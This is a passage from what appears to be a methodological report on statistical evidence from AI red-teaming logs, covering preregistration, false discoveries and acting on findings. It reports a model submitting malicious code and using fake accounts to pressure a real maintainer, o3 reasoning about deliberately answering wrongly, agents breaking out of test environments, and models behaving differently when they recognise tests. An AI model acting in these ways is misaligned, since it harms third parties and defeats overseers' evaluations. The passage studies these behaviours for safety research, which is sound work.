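Suppose the analyst expects attacks on one model to succeed 5% of the time without a deadline and 8% with one. With *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> for the two rates, the number of transcripts needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

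The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, and the 0.842 is for 80% power. For 90% power, the 0.842 becomes 1.282.

| True success rates | Transcripts per group, 80% power | Transcripts per group, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 8% | 1,060 | 1,410 |
| 5% and 6.5% | 3,780 | 5,060 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 3,100 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,750 | 10,370 |

Because searches exaggerate the differences they find, the analyst should plan for a smaller difference than the log showed. If the true difference is 1.5 points instead of 3, a repeat with 1,060 transcripts per group has only about 32% power.

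The larger repeat also makes a negative result more informative. If deadlines made no difference, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±1.9 points around the estimate with 1,060 transcripts per group and about ±1.0 point with 3,780, so only the larger repeat would usually rule out a difference of 1.5 points.

These numbers assume independent transcripts. Suppose instead that each attacker always mentions deadlines or never does, and that the correlation within attackers is 0.05. With 100 attempts per person, each group then needs about 6,300 transcripts from 63 people, rather than 1,060 independent transcripts. With ten attempts per person, each group needs about 1,540 transcripts from 154 people. If each person instead makes some attempts that mention deadlines and some that don't, in random order, about 1,060 transcripts per group are enough, provided that deadlines have a similar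 effect for everyone.

### What to fix in advance

A preregistration is a dated, fixed statement of a hypothesis and the planned analysis, written before the test data exist or before the analyst sees them. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents. The table shows an invented registration of the deadline claim, adapted from that template.

| Item | Invented entry |
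|---|---|
| Claim | Mentioning a deadline raises the rate of harmful compliance in model A |
| Model | The exact version, how the analyst reaches it, and the dates of access |
| Prompts | The full system prompt, the instructions to attackers, and the rule for choosing which attempts mention a deadline |
| Settings | Sampling temperature, maximum length, number of turns and limit on retries |
| Sample | 200 new attackers, each making 20 attempts with a deadline and 20 without |
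| Scanner | Its model, version and rubric, and the number of human labels that will check it |
| Exclusions | Runs that end in a technical fault; a refusal counts as a failed attack |
| Test | A comparison within each attacker, two-sided, at the 0.05 threshold |
| Success | The whole 95% interval is above zero |
| Failure | The interval includes zero and excludes a rise of 1.5 points |
| Any other result | Inconclusive |
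| Earlier trials | Six wordings of the instructions, tried on 300 attempts that the analysis will leave out |

A product name such as "GPT-4" is too vague, because a company can change the model behind it. For a model with openly available weights, Vaccaro asks for the exact file and any compression. The template also fixes limits on time and output length, since an agent with more time or a longer output limit may adopt a different strategy. It requires a rule for refusals because excluding them, retrying them or counting them as a category can give different results.

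Even a few such choices can produce many specifications. Vaccaro's anchoring simulation had 2,430, from combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. The anchoring index is zero when there is no effect and typically 0.3 to 0.6 in people. Across the simulation's specifications, it ranged from below zero to above 1. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration, not as an estimate of how strongly models anchor.

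A researcher who fixes one specification in advance can't choose among the 2,430 afterwards, but that specification may still be unusual. For a broad claim, Vaccaro suggests registering a set of models and prompts and a rule for combining their results, then reporting every result. The analyst of the example database could register ten wordings of a deadline and test their average effect.

The plan can include decisions that depend on early results if it states the rule for making them. In one of Vaccaro's examples, a researcher plans to make a task easier if pilot accuracy is below 20% and harder if it is above 90%. A researcher who discovers a mistake in the plan can depart from it, but should disclose and justify the change. Unplanned analyses are also acceptable if the researcher labels them exploratory.

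### Trying the model before registering

A psychologist who registers an experiment usually has to recruit new participants before seeing the result, but an AI researcher can privately run the whole experiment on an available model, adjust it until it works, and then register it. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophy of prediction, discusses a similar pretence, in which a scientist fits a theory to known data and then claims to have predicted them.

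New random samples give some protection against chance findings. Suppose the researcher privately tries 20 independent settings to find a pattern that does not exist. The chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. If that setting succeeded only because the model's replies varied, it has a 5% chance of succeeding again in a fresh run. But if the setting consistently biases the scanner towards one label, the registered run will reproduce the error.

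Vaccaro reports an objection by Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. She answers that low cost makes it easier to search for a favourable setting, so committing to a plan in advance matters more. The template asks researchers to disclose earlier trials and to confirm that they have not begun collecting the test data. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can lie, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. Publishing the code does not solve the problem, because others can repeat the chosen analysis but cannot see the ones the researcher abandoned.

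### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stronger safeguard in which the researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible model families, and runs the test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company developing that model can try the procedure on it in advance. The registration must define eligibility precisely enough for an outsider to judge whether any new release qualifies, for example with a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. It must also specify what happens if the model gives too many unusable answers.

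The researchers tested the idea on two labelling tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews were written by AI, although all the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, although the second day was lower only about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies, and wrote some prompts to encourage the false conclusion.

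A combination counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. The protocol blocked a manipulation if the same combination failed on the next model.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
| Blocked by the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
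| 95% interval for the share blocked | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven combinations had manipulated the previous model, but six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

The 73% is easier to interpret alongside the success rate of all combinations. In the food task, 24% of usable results (44 of 184) crossed the threshold, and 27% of successful manipulations carried over to the next model. Choosing a combination because it had worked on the previous model therefore gave almost no advantage, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. In the review task, 12% of usable results (23 of 197) crossed the threshold, but 26% of successful manipulations carried over, so choosing combinations this way still helped.

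Combinations still carry over in about 27% of cases, far more than the 5% that a statistical test would normally allow. Much of this comes from the lenient threshold. A model picking between the two days at random would choose the second in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires 59%. Only two of the 184 food results reached that level, and neither did so on the next model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many small manipulations do not transfer, but very few of its manipulations were strong enough to pass a conventional test.

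The protocol blocked at least 60% of manipulations even when a simulated researcher chose the most promising combination, and at least 50% when all the models came from one company. It detected real differences in the food diaries about as often as a repeat on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without registering the claim would not have been enough, because four of the six later models could still be manipulated with at least one combination.

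### When a finding belongs to one model

In these experiments, the language models were scanners. Each new model labelled the same peer reviews, so a true conclusion about the reviews should not depend on which competent model labelled them. An analyst of a stored log can use the same protocol by registering the claim, then relabelling the transcripts with the next eligible model.

A safety finding usually concerns how the tested model behaves, and a new model may behave differently. Its developer may have trained it to resist a known attack or used different data. For example, training on insecure code consistently produced emergent misalignment in only some of the models researchers tested. If deadlines weaken model A's safe behaviour but not its successor's, the claim about model A can still be correct.

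The analyst should therefore register two claims, one about the present version and one about later models. To limit secret trials on the present version, an outside team can draw the test scenarios at random after the registration date or recruit attackers the analyst has never met. The evaluator's software can also record every earlier query to the model.

### From an incident to controlled reruns

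In 2026, UK AISI used controlled reruns to study a security incident in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July, during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. The institute found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

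Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of Mythos 5. The count establishes that the behaviour occurred, and its rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. The count does not show what caused the behaviour. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise, so one possible explanation was that it lacked evidence that they were real.

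Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the task from a summary of the stored transcript, just before the model submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary, then added 0 to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The agents had no internet access, and another AI system simulated the responses to their actions. Ten models each completed 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

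Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Only 25 runs included all 16, so the true rate of attack in that condition could be as low as about 86%, but lack of information is still clearly a poor explanation. The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

In separate runs, the researchers asked the models directly about the situation. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Because the result depended partly on the question's wording, a registration should specify that wording as well as the test.

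Another comparison in the report remains exploratory. The researchers compiled a list of 15 invalid reasons that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 gave such reasons most often. But they built the list from answers the models had already given. If many of the items came from Mythos 5, the list would cover its mistakes better than those of other models. To confirm the result, the researchers would need to apply the same list, unchanged, to new answers.

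All these reruns began from one transcript, so even thousands of them could not show how common the behaviour was in other situations. The researchers therefore created 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and gave them to eight models.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
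| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The 500 runs of Mythos 5 are five attempts at each of 100 scenarios, so they provide less information about new situations than runs of 500 separate scenarios would. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. But these problems are far too small to explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. If an analyst had registered the claim for Anthropic's next Mythos model, it would have failed, even though the finding about Mythos 5 was correct.

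### Models that recognise a test

Another possible explanation for the improvement in Anthropic's newer models is that they are better at recognising tests of their behaviour. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in only 2% of the simulated scenarios, and the newer models wrote this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

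Suppose two models attack in 60% of runs when they do not recognise a test and never when they do. If one recognises 2% of tests and the other 80%, their measured attack rates will be about 59% and 12%. A registered analysis of thousands of new transcripts would confirm this difference, although the models would behave identically outside tests.

Believing its surroundings are simulated can also make a model look worse, because it may take actions that it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident. But they advise evaluators against dismissing misbehaviour because a model called the setting simulated, since Mythos 5 had called real people simulated.

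The analyst should register how to detect signs that a model recognised a test, then report the result for all runs and separately for runs with and without those signs. A large difference between the two groups would be a reason to build more realistic tests before making claims about ordinary use. Discarding every run in which a model mentions a test is a poor remedy, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down, and the remaining runs may contain easier or less suspicious scenarios.

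### Whether it matters when a hypothesis was stated

Preregistration is based on the assumption that evidence is stronger when the hypothesis came before the data. Philosophers have disputed this for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it.

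In *A Theory of Probable Inference* (1883), Charles Sanders Peirce argued for stating a hypothesis before examining the data, which he called predesignation. He took the first five poets in a biographical dictionary, who died at 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. In each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Peirce found two more such regularities, and saw no reason to expect any of the three to hold for the next poet's age. Anyone who searches long enough will find something that the members of a small sample have in common, including a sample of ten transcripts in which attacks succeeded.

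Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, names Mill and Keynes among the philosophers who rejected predictivism. Many Bayesians make a similar objection. In Bayes' theorem, the probability that a pattern is real depends on its probability before the data and on how well the data fit each possibility, not on when someone proposed the hypothesis. For example, in the earlier search of 1,000 questions, 61% of the findings are false whether the analyst thought of the questions before or after seeing the data.

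This reply is correct if the reader knows how plausible the pattern was and sees all the results. But readers usually see only what the analyst chose to report. The date of the hypothesis is then indirect evidence of how the analyst arrived at it.

Maher illustrates this with a coin. Two people predict heads on the 100th toss. One correctly predicted each of the first 99 tosses beforehand, while the other watched them and read back the results. Both have the same record of heads and tails, but only the first has given us a reason to trust the prediction, because correctly predicting 99 tosses suggests a reliable method. Similarly, when an analyst's registered claims keep succeeding on new transcripts, that is also evidence that the analyst's way of finding patterns works.

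In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober attribute the problem with building a theory to fit known data to overfitting, which means fitting the theory to accidental features of the data. They suggest that the method is defective only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. Someone who used all the data but penalised needless complexity may have a better theory than someone who made a lucky prediction from half of the data. On this view, a complete list of the questions asked, with a suitable correction, can replace registration, but a language model that proposes patterns after reading transcripts doesn't produce such a list.

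The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Searching until something looks significant is not a severe test, because the search would probably have found something even if the claim were false. An unrestricted search weakens the evidence for claims about differences in rates, but not for individual events that can be checked directly. For example, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins and could check each one it found.

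*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) argues that a statistical test is informative only if it follows closely from a theory, and that registering a test does little to improve a weak theory. This is a strong objection to a claim about why deadlines work, because a successful registered test would show that messages with deadlines succeed more often, but not whether the reason is urgency, sympathy or the mention of a date. The objection matters less to a team that only needs to know whether the difference is real and large enough to fix.

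### What preregistration has changed

Most of the evidence on the effects of preregistration comes from psychology. Vaccaro cites three studies to support the view that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more negative results. In *The meaningfulness of effect sizes in psychological research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a typical correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. In *An excess of positive results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist.

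These differences may arise partly because Registered Reports remove both the journal's preference for positive results and the researcher's freedom to change the analysis. Researchers may also choose this format to test riskier hypotheses or to repeat work they doubt.

The remaining study, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024), contradicts the claim. It compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects, although they had larger samples and their researchers more often calculated power beforehand. Preregistration alone may therefore change how researchers plan a study more than what they report. Its effect is probably greater when a journal or another outside body checks the plan and commits to publishing the result.

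## Reporting and acting on findings before they are confirmed

A registered test on new transcripts can take weeks, and a safety team often has to decide sooner whether to report a pattern and whether to change a model because of it. The evidence needed to report a pattern depends on the kind of claim the team is making, while the evidence needed to act on it depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false pattern or ignoring a real one.

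### What each kind of claim needs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for a log analysis depends on its goal. When an evaluator searches for coding agents that delete a database, for example, the events are rare and easy to check by reading, so false flags do little harm and the evaluator should focus on not missing a deletion. An analyst who wants to relate a behaviour to success or failure needs a more carefully calibrated scanner, and an analyst exploring a causal claim must consider both false flags and missed cases.

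The table applies this principle to the four kinds of claim, with invented examples.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Model A gave an attacker working malicious code | A complete, authentic transcript that a second person reads the same way |
| Prevalence | 5% of attacks in the log end in harmful compliance | A stated denominator, a known way of sampling, the scanner's errors in both directions, and an interval |
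| Association | Attacks succeed more often when the writer claims a medical job | All of that, plus the number of questions asked, a correction, a test that allows for repeated attackers, and negative controls |
| Cause | Claiming a medical job makes attacks succeed | An experiment that changes only the claim |

An analyst can report an incident without a false discovery rate, because the claim is about one event that the analyst can check directly. To authenticate the incident, the analyst confirms which version of the model ran, that the record is complete, and that the model was not instructed to behave as it did. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without seeing all the instructions it received. A scanner's flag alone does not establish an incident, since most flags for a rare behaviour can be wrong.

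A real incident can still be misinterpreted. Dubois and colleagues warn against inferring that AI systems have abilities from anecdotes or descriptive statistics, and cite *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025). *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals.

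Kirgis and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly. The transcript shows that o3 can produce this reasoning, but not how often it does so or whether the reasoning reflects a stable aim.

Kirgis and colleagues hold that a safety analysis may need only a small number of identified incidents, which is one reply to the complaint about anecdotes. Both views are right, but about different claims. The ape researchers wanted to show a general ability, which a few striking cases cannot do, whereas a security team may only need to know that an agent can get out of its test environment. Saying that an agent is "scheming" is a claim about the causes of its behavior, so it needs stronger evidence than a few incidents.

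Prevalence claims often use the wrong denominator. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's published description of its Claude 2 model, which reports responses worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its responses was worse than the refusal, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. The description does not give this rate, which is the one that matters to users.

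Some prevalence claims in the UK AI Security Institute's study of 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts are much better supported than others. About 30% of one model's transcripts were full of near-identical refusals. The researchers found this by checking unusually long transcripts and confirmed it with a keyword search. The model had not really attempted those tasks, so its score was weak evidence of whether it could solve them. Other rates came from a language-model scanner that covered only 20 tasks, and the researchers say they accept its labels as accurate "for readability". They also say that a better procedure would sample transcripts in a way that puts statistical limits on how common a feature is.

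Claims that something did not happen are harder to support than claims that it did. The first search behind Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The three findings still stood, but the search could no longer support the claim that there were only three break-ins.

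Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would do so about one time in 20. All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so finding them shows little about how well the search would detect a different kind of break-in.

### One harmful output against a clean test

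Kaur calculates how far one harmful output, or none, should change a reader's mind about a model's safety. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at some higher rate or at half that rate, and an evaluator tries 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. With *p* for the higher rate and *n* for the number of prompts, the formulas are

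ratio for a clean test = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

ratio for exactly one harm = 2 × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

A ratio above 1 favours the higher rate. The table also shows how probable the higher rate becomes for a reader who began at 50%.

| Higher and lower rate | Ratio, clean test | Ratio, one harm | Probability after a clean test | Probability after one harm |
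|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 49% | 66% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 44% | 61% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 7% | 13% |

When harm is rare, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean test, though neither is strong. The two are equally informative at a higher rate of about 0.13%, and above that the clean test is stronger. In the last row, even one harmful output favours the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five.

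The same harmful output can be far stronger evidence that the model can produce such output at all. If the procedure for reproducing it would succeed by mistake only 1% of the time, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 100 for that claim, and a clean test has a ratio of about 1. Kaur warns against comparing the 100 with the 0.77 for a clean test on the earlier claim, because the two ratios are for different claims.

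The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, that the scorer is right and that the two rates are the only possibilities. To apply the result to ordinary use, the evaluator must also assume that the test prompts resemble what users will send. If the 520 prompts came from families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide as much information as roughly 274 independent prompts, and the ratio for a clean test would rise from 0.77 to about 0.87.

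Readers will also overestimate the danger if they hear only about a category that produced a harmful output. If an evaluator tests 20 categories of harm in this way and every one has the lower rate of 0.05%, the chance that at least one produces a harmful output is still more than 99%.

For human attackers, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, one failure is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as a clean test of about 4,400 prompts at the rates in the middle row. If it would instead succeed 85% of the time against the acceptable model, a failure is only weak evidence. The evaluator therefore needs to try the method on a model known to have the weakness, and Kaur finds that laboratories rarely report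 the results of such tests.

### A proposed scale for reporting patterns

Readers need to know which of these checks a claim has passed. The following scale is a proposal, not an existing standard. Each level includes the disclosures of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the analyst has done | What the report must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Found the pattern in a search | The number of questions asked, or that nobody knows it; the transcripts searched; the scanner's version and known errors; who can see the code and logs |
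| Tested on held-back data | Tested the fixed claim on transcripts that did not suggest it | How and when the data were split; how many claims were tested; earlier uses of the holdout; scanner errors in each group |
| Replicated on new runs | Repeated the test on newly generated transcripts | The registration; the exact model version; what changed from the log; every registered result, including failures |
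| Replicated by others | A separate team repeated the test | What the teams shared, such as prompts or a scanner; how to obtain the code and logs; any failed attempts |

Two teams that use the same faulty scanner will make the same mistake, so the top level of the scale should require a different scanner or human labels. The scale measures only how well a pattern has been tested, so a lead about a dangerous behaviour may deserve attention before a thoroughly replicated pattern in how a model formats tables.

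Here is one invented finding from the example database, reported at two levels.

> This is an unconfirmed lead. Among 10,000 attacks by 100 people, those in which the writer claimed a medical job succeeded 8.0% of the time (120 of 1,500), compared with 4.5% for the rest (380 of 8,500). A language model proposed this pattern and 39 others after reading 500 of the transcripts. Nobody knows how many patterns it considered, so this report gives no p-value. Nobody has compared the scanner's errors in the two groups. The code is public, but the transcripts are confidential.

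> This finding has been tested on held-back data. Before the search, the team set aside 10,000 attacks by 100 other people. It later tested five of the 40 proposed patterns on them, once each. Attacks that claimed a medical job succeeded in 106 of 1,500 cases (7.1%), compared with 394 of the 8,500 other attacks (4.6%). Allowing for repeated attackers, the difference is 2.4 points (95% interval 0.8 to 4.1; p = 0.005, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01). People who did not know the claim labelled 100 flagged and 200 unflagged transcripts from each group. They confirmed 94 flags in the medical group and 92 in the other. They found no missed cases, but there could still be some in up to about 1.5% of each group's unflagged transcripts. The team has not tried new attackers, another scanner or other models.

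The later report should replace the 3.5-point difference with the 2.4-point one, because the search selected the larger figure. It should also keep the sentence about missed cases, which could account for part of the difference.

A report can include interesting observations and still be candid about how strong its evidence is. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software from UK AISI for examining very long agent runs. The software was tried on a single run, in which an AI agent wrote a machine-learning paper. A language model labelled each of the lead agent's 580 outputs by type of research activity, and classed only two as forming hypotheses, compared with 56 as reflecting.

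Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the scanner may have missed them because it could give each output only one label. Five repeated readings agreed on 82% of the outputs, but the researchers note that consistent labels can still be wrong. They call the analysis "descriptive rather than confirmatory" and say that confirming it would require more runs and tasks, labels from independent experts and a statistical model.

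Another of their results justifies that label. The agent began a new phase of work within three steps of 18 of the 57 messages (32%) it received from a human operator. Pilditch and colleagues rightly present the 18 as a count of coincidences and not as an effect of the messages. The run had 129 phases in 554 steps, so if the phases had begun at random points, a new one would have followed a message within three steps about half the time, which is more often than observed.

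Drug regulators have long used a similar sequence for suspected side effects. In the European Union, a signal is information suggesting that a medicine might cause harm. Assessors validate the signal, confirm it and then assess it in full. Confirming a signal means that the regulator's safety committee should examine it, not that the medicine causes the harm. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a quarterly list of potential signals and states that listing a drug does not mean the agency has concluded that the drug carries the risk.

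Voluntary reports of drug side effects resemble red-teaming logs, because nobody knows how many people took the drug without incident or decided not to report a problem. But an evaluator can often rerun the model, which makes confirmation faster. Also, a regulator assigns a drug safety signal's status, whereas AI analysts would be grading their own findings, so what they disclose at each level matters more than the level's name.

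### Acting on a finding that is probably false

A team does not have to believe a finding to be right to act on it. Suppose an action costs *C* whether or not the pattern is real, and averts a loss *L* if it is. With *q* for the probability that the pattern is real, doing nothing has an expected loss of *qL*, and acting costs *C*. The team should therefore act when

*q* > *C* / *L*

In the search where 61% of findings are false, a typical finding has a 39% chance of being real. If the loss from ignoring a real finding is ten times *C*, the cost of acting, then a 10% chance is enough to justify acting. At 39%, acting averts an expected loss of 3.9*C*, so it is the right decision even though the finding is probably false.

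Kaur applies the same reasoning to releasing a model, but counts a delay as a harm only if the model turns out to be safe. If releasing an unsafe model would be ten times as bad as a needless delay, that changes the threshold from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11. Kaur also converts the rule into a sample size. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad, and the evaluator starts from even odds, a clean test needs 915 independent prompts when the higher rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

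The rule compares one action with doing nothing, but a team usually has several options. The table gives invented figures, in staff days, for the work and losses involved.

| Action | Cost | Loss averted if the pattern is real | Probability needed | Expected net saving at 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag such messages for human review | 4 | 100 | 4% | 35 |
| Retrain the model | 60 | 180 | 33% | 10 |
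| Delay the release | 150 | 190 | 79% | −76 |

Retraining satisfies the rule, but flagging the messages is better because it saves more. Doing both would take more work than retraining alone and avert no more, and the expected saving would be only 6 days. A reversible measure that takes little work often makes a more laborious one unnecessary until there is more evidence.

The team could also test findings before acting on them. Suppose it retests all 77.5 findings from that search with 80% power. A finding that fails the repeat still has about a 12% chance of being real. If the loss is ten times the cost, the team should act on the finding even if it fails, so there is no reason to wait for the repeat. If the loss is only five times the cost, the threshold for acting rises to 20%, and the team should not act on a finding that fails. Testing first is then worthwhile if each test costs less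 than about 0.27*C* and the delay does little harm.

The loss used in the rule will usually be too high if it is calculated from the difference seen in the search, because searches exaggerate differences. The 39% probability accounts only for chance, so it should be lower if a scanner error or a skilled attacker might explain the pattern. Reading a sample of flagged transcripts may take a day and can change the probability a great deal, so it is a sensible first step for almost any lead.

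A more serious objection is that the rule justifies acting on any lead if the possible loss is large enough. If the loss would be 1,000 times the burden of acting, a 0.1% chance that the lead is real is enough, and an analyst could produce hundreds of such leads. The rule is sound for a single lead, but a team doesn't have time to act on hundreds. It should rank possible actions by how much loss they are expected to prevent per hour of work, and require some evidence for both the pattern and the size of the loss.

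### What false alarms cost

The most visible harm is wasted work. If the team in the example acts on all 77.5 findings and each fix takes two weeks, it will spend about 95 working weeks fixing weaknesses that do not exist. This is still better than doing nothing if each of the 30 useful fixes prevents a loss ten times as large as the work of a fix, because the losses prevented then far exceed the total work. If each loss is only twice as large, acting on every finding would do more harm than good.

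A fix can also damage the product. Suppose a developer trains a model to be more suspicious of people who claim a medical job, because of a pattern that was false. Suppose also that the model answers a million ordinary messages a day, 2% of them mention such a job, and the model now refuses an extra 5% of those. It will then turn away 1,000 legitimate requests a day, many of them from real nurses and doctors. *C* should include this harm, which is easy to omit because it falls on users.

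A developer can measure needless refusals with harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, one of the benchmarks that Kaur examines, contains 250 such prompts. But a general test may include few prompts about medical jobs, and an increase of 1 percentage point would change only two or three answers out of 250. The developer should therefore write a larger set of harmless prompts that contain the feature the fix targets.

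False alarms also make people less attentive to later warnings. Suppose engineers who receive all 77.5 findings grow tired of false alarms and act on only a haphazard selection of the findings. With the stricter threshold of 0.001, they would receive about 11 findings, ten of them true. If the loss is ten times the cost, the short list is more useful once the engineers act on fewer than 40% of the long one. An analyst can limit this damage by labelling unconfirmed findings as leads and announcing failed repeats as prominently as the original findings.

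### What existing guidance asks for

Published guidance covers most of the necessary steps, but not the number of questions an analyst asks. The broadest official document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the European Union produced it for independent evaluators.

| Guidance | Data to keep separate | Treatment of uncertainty | Correction for many questions |
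|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues (UK AISI, CAISI, METR and others) | A validation set for the scanner | Suitable tests, for example hierarchical models | Not requested |
| Kirgis and colleagues' four principles | Transcripts not used to refine the rubric | Risk ratios, and regression in larger samples | Not requested |
| International Network | Sets for exploring, tuning and final evaluation | Standard errors or intervals | Not requested |

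The International Network's rules on splitting data are the most specific. Under these rules, an evaluator explores with two to five test items, adjusts prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the rest, and reports results only from the remaining 20% to 30%. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It also asks for a record of every setting tried and discarded, and considers preregistration best practice.

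However, the document is mainly about measuring what models can do. It excludes red-teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, the areas where most log searches take place. Anyone reporting a pattern would still benefit from its advice to keep full logs, including those of the grading language model, along with the model version, provider and exact code.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, also announced draft advice in January 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting results. The draft, too, covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST expects CAISI to produce voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

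Dubois and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem when they tell analysts to avoid cherry-picking and to report figures for the whole population of transcripts. An analyst who follows this advice won't present one vivid transcript as typical, but could still examine 1,000 population-level differences and report only one. They could also validate the scanner, allow for repeated attackers and give an interval for every estimate, as these documents advise, and still publish a list of findings that is 61% false. Most of this gap would close if analysts reporting a pattern also had to state how many questions they asked, and either correct for that number or call the pattern a lead.

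Companies' reports often omit basic counts. Kaur examined nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur proposes a template that includes these figures and the strongest claim they support.

### Findings from logs that outsiders cannot see

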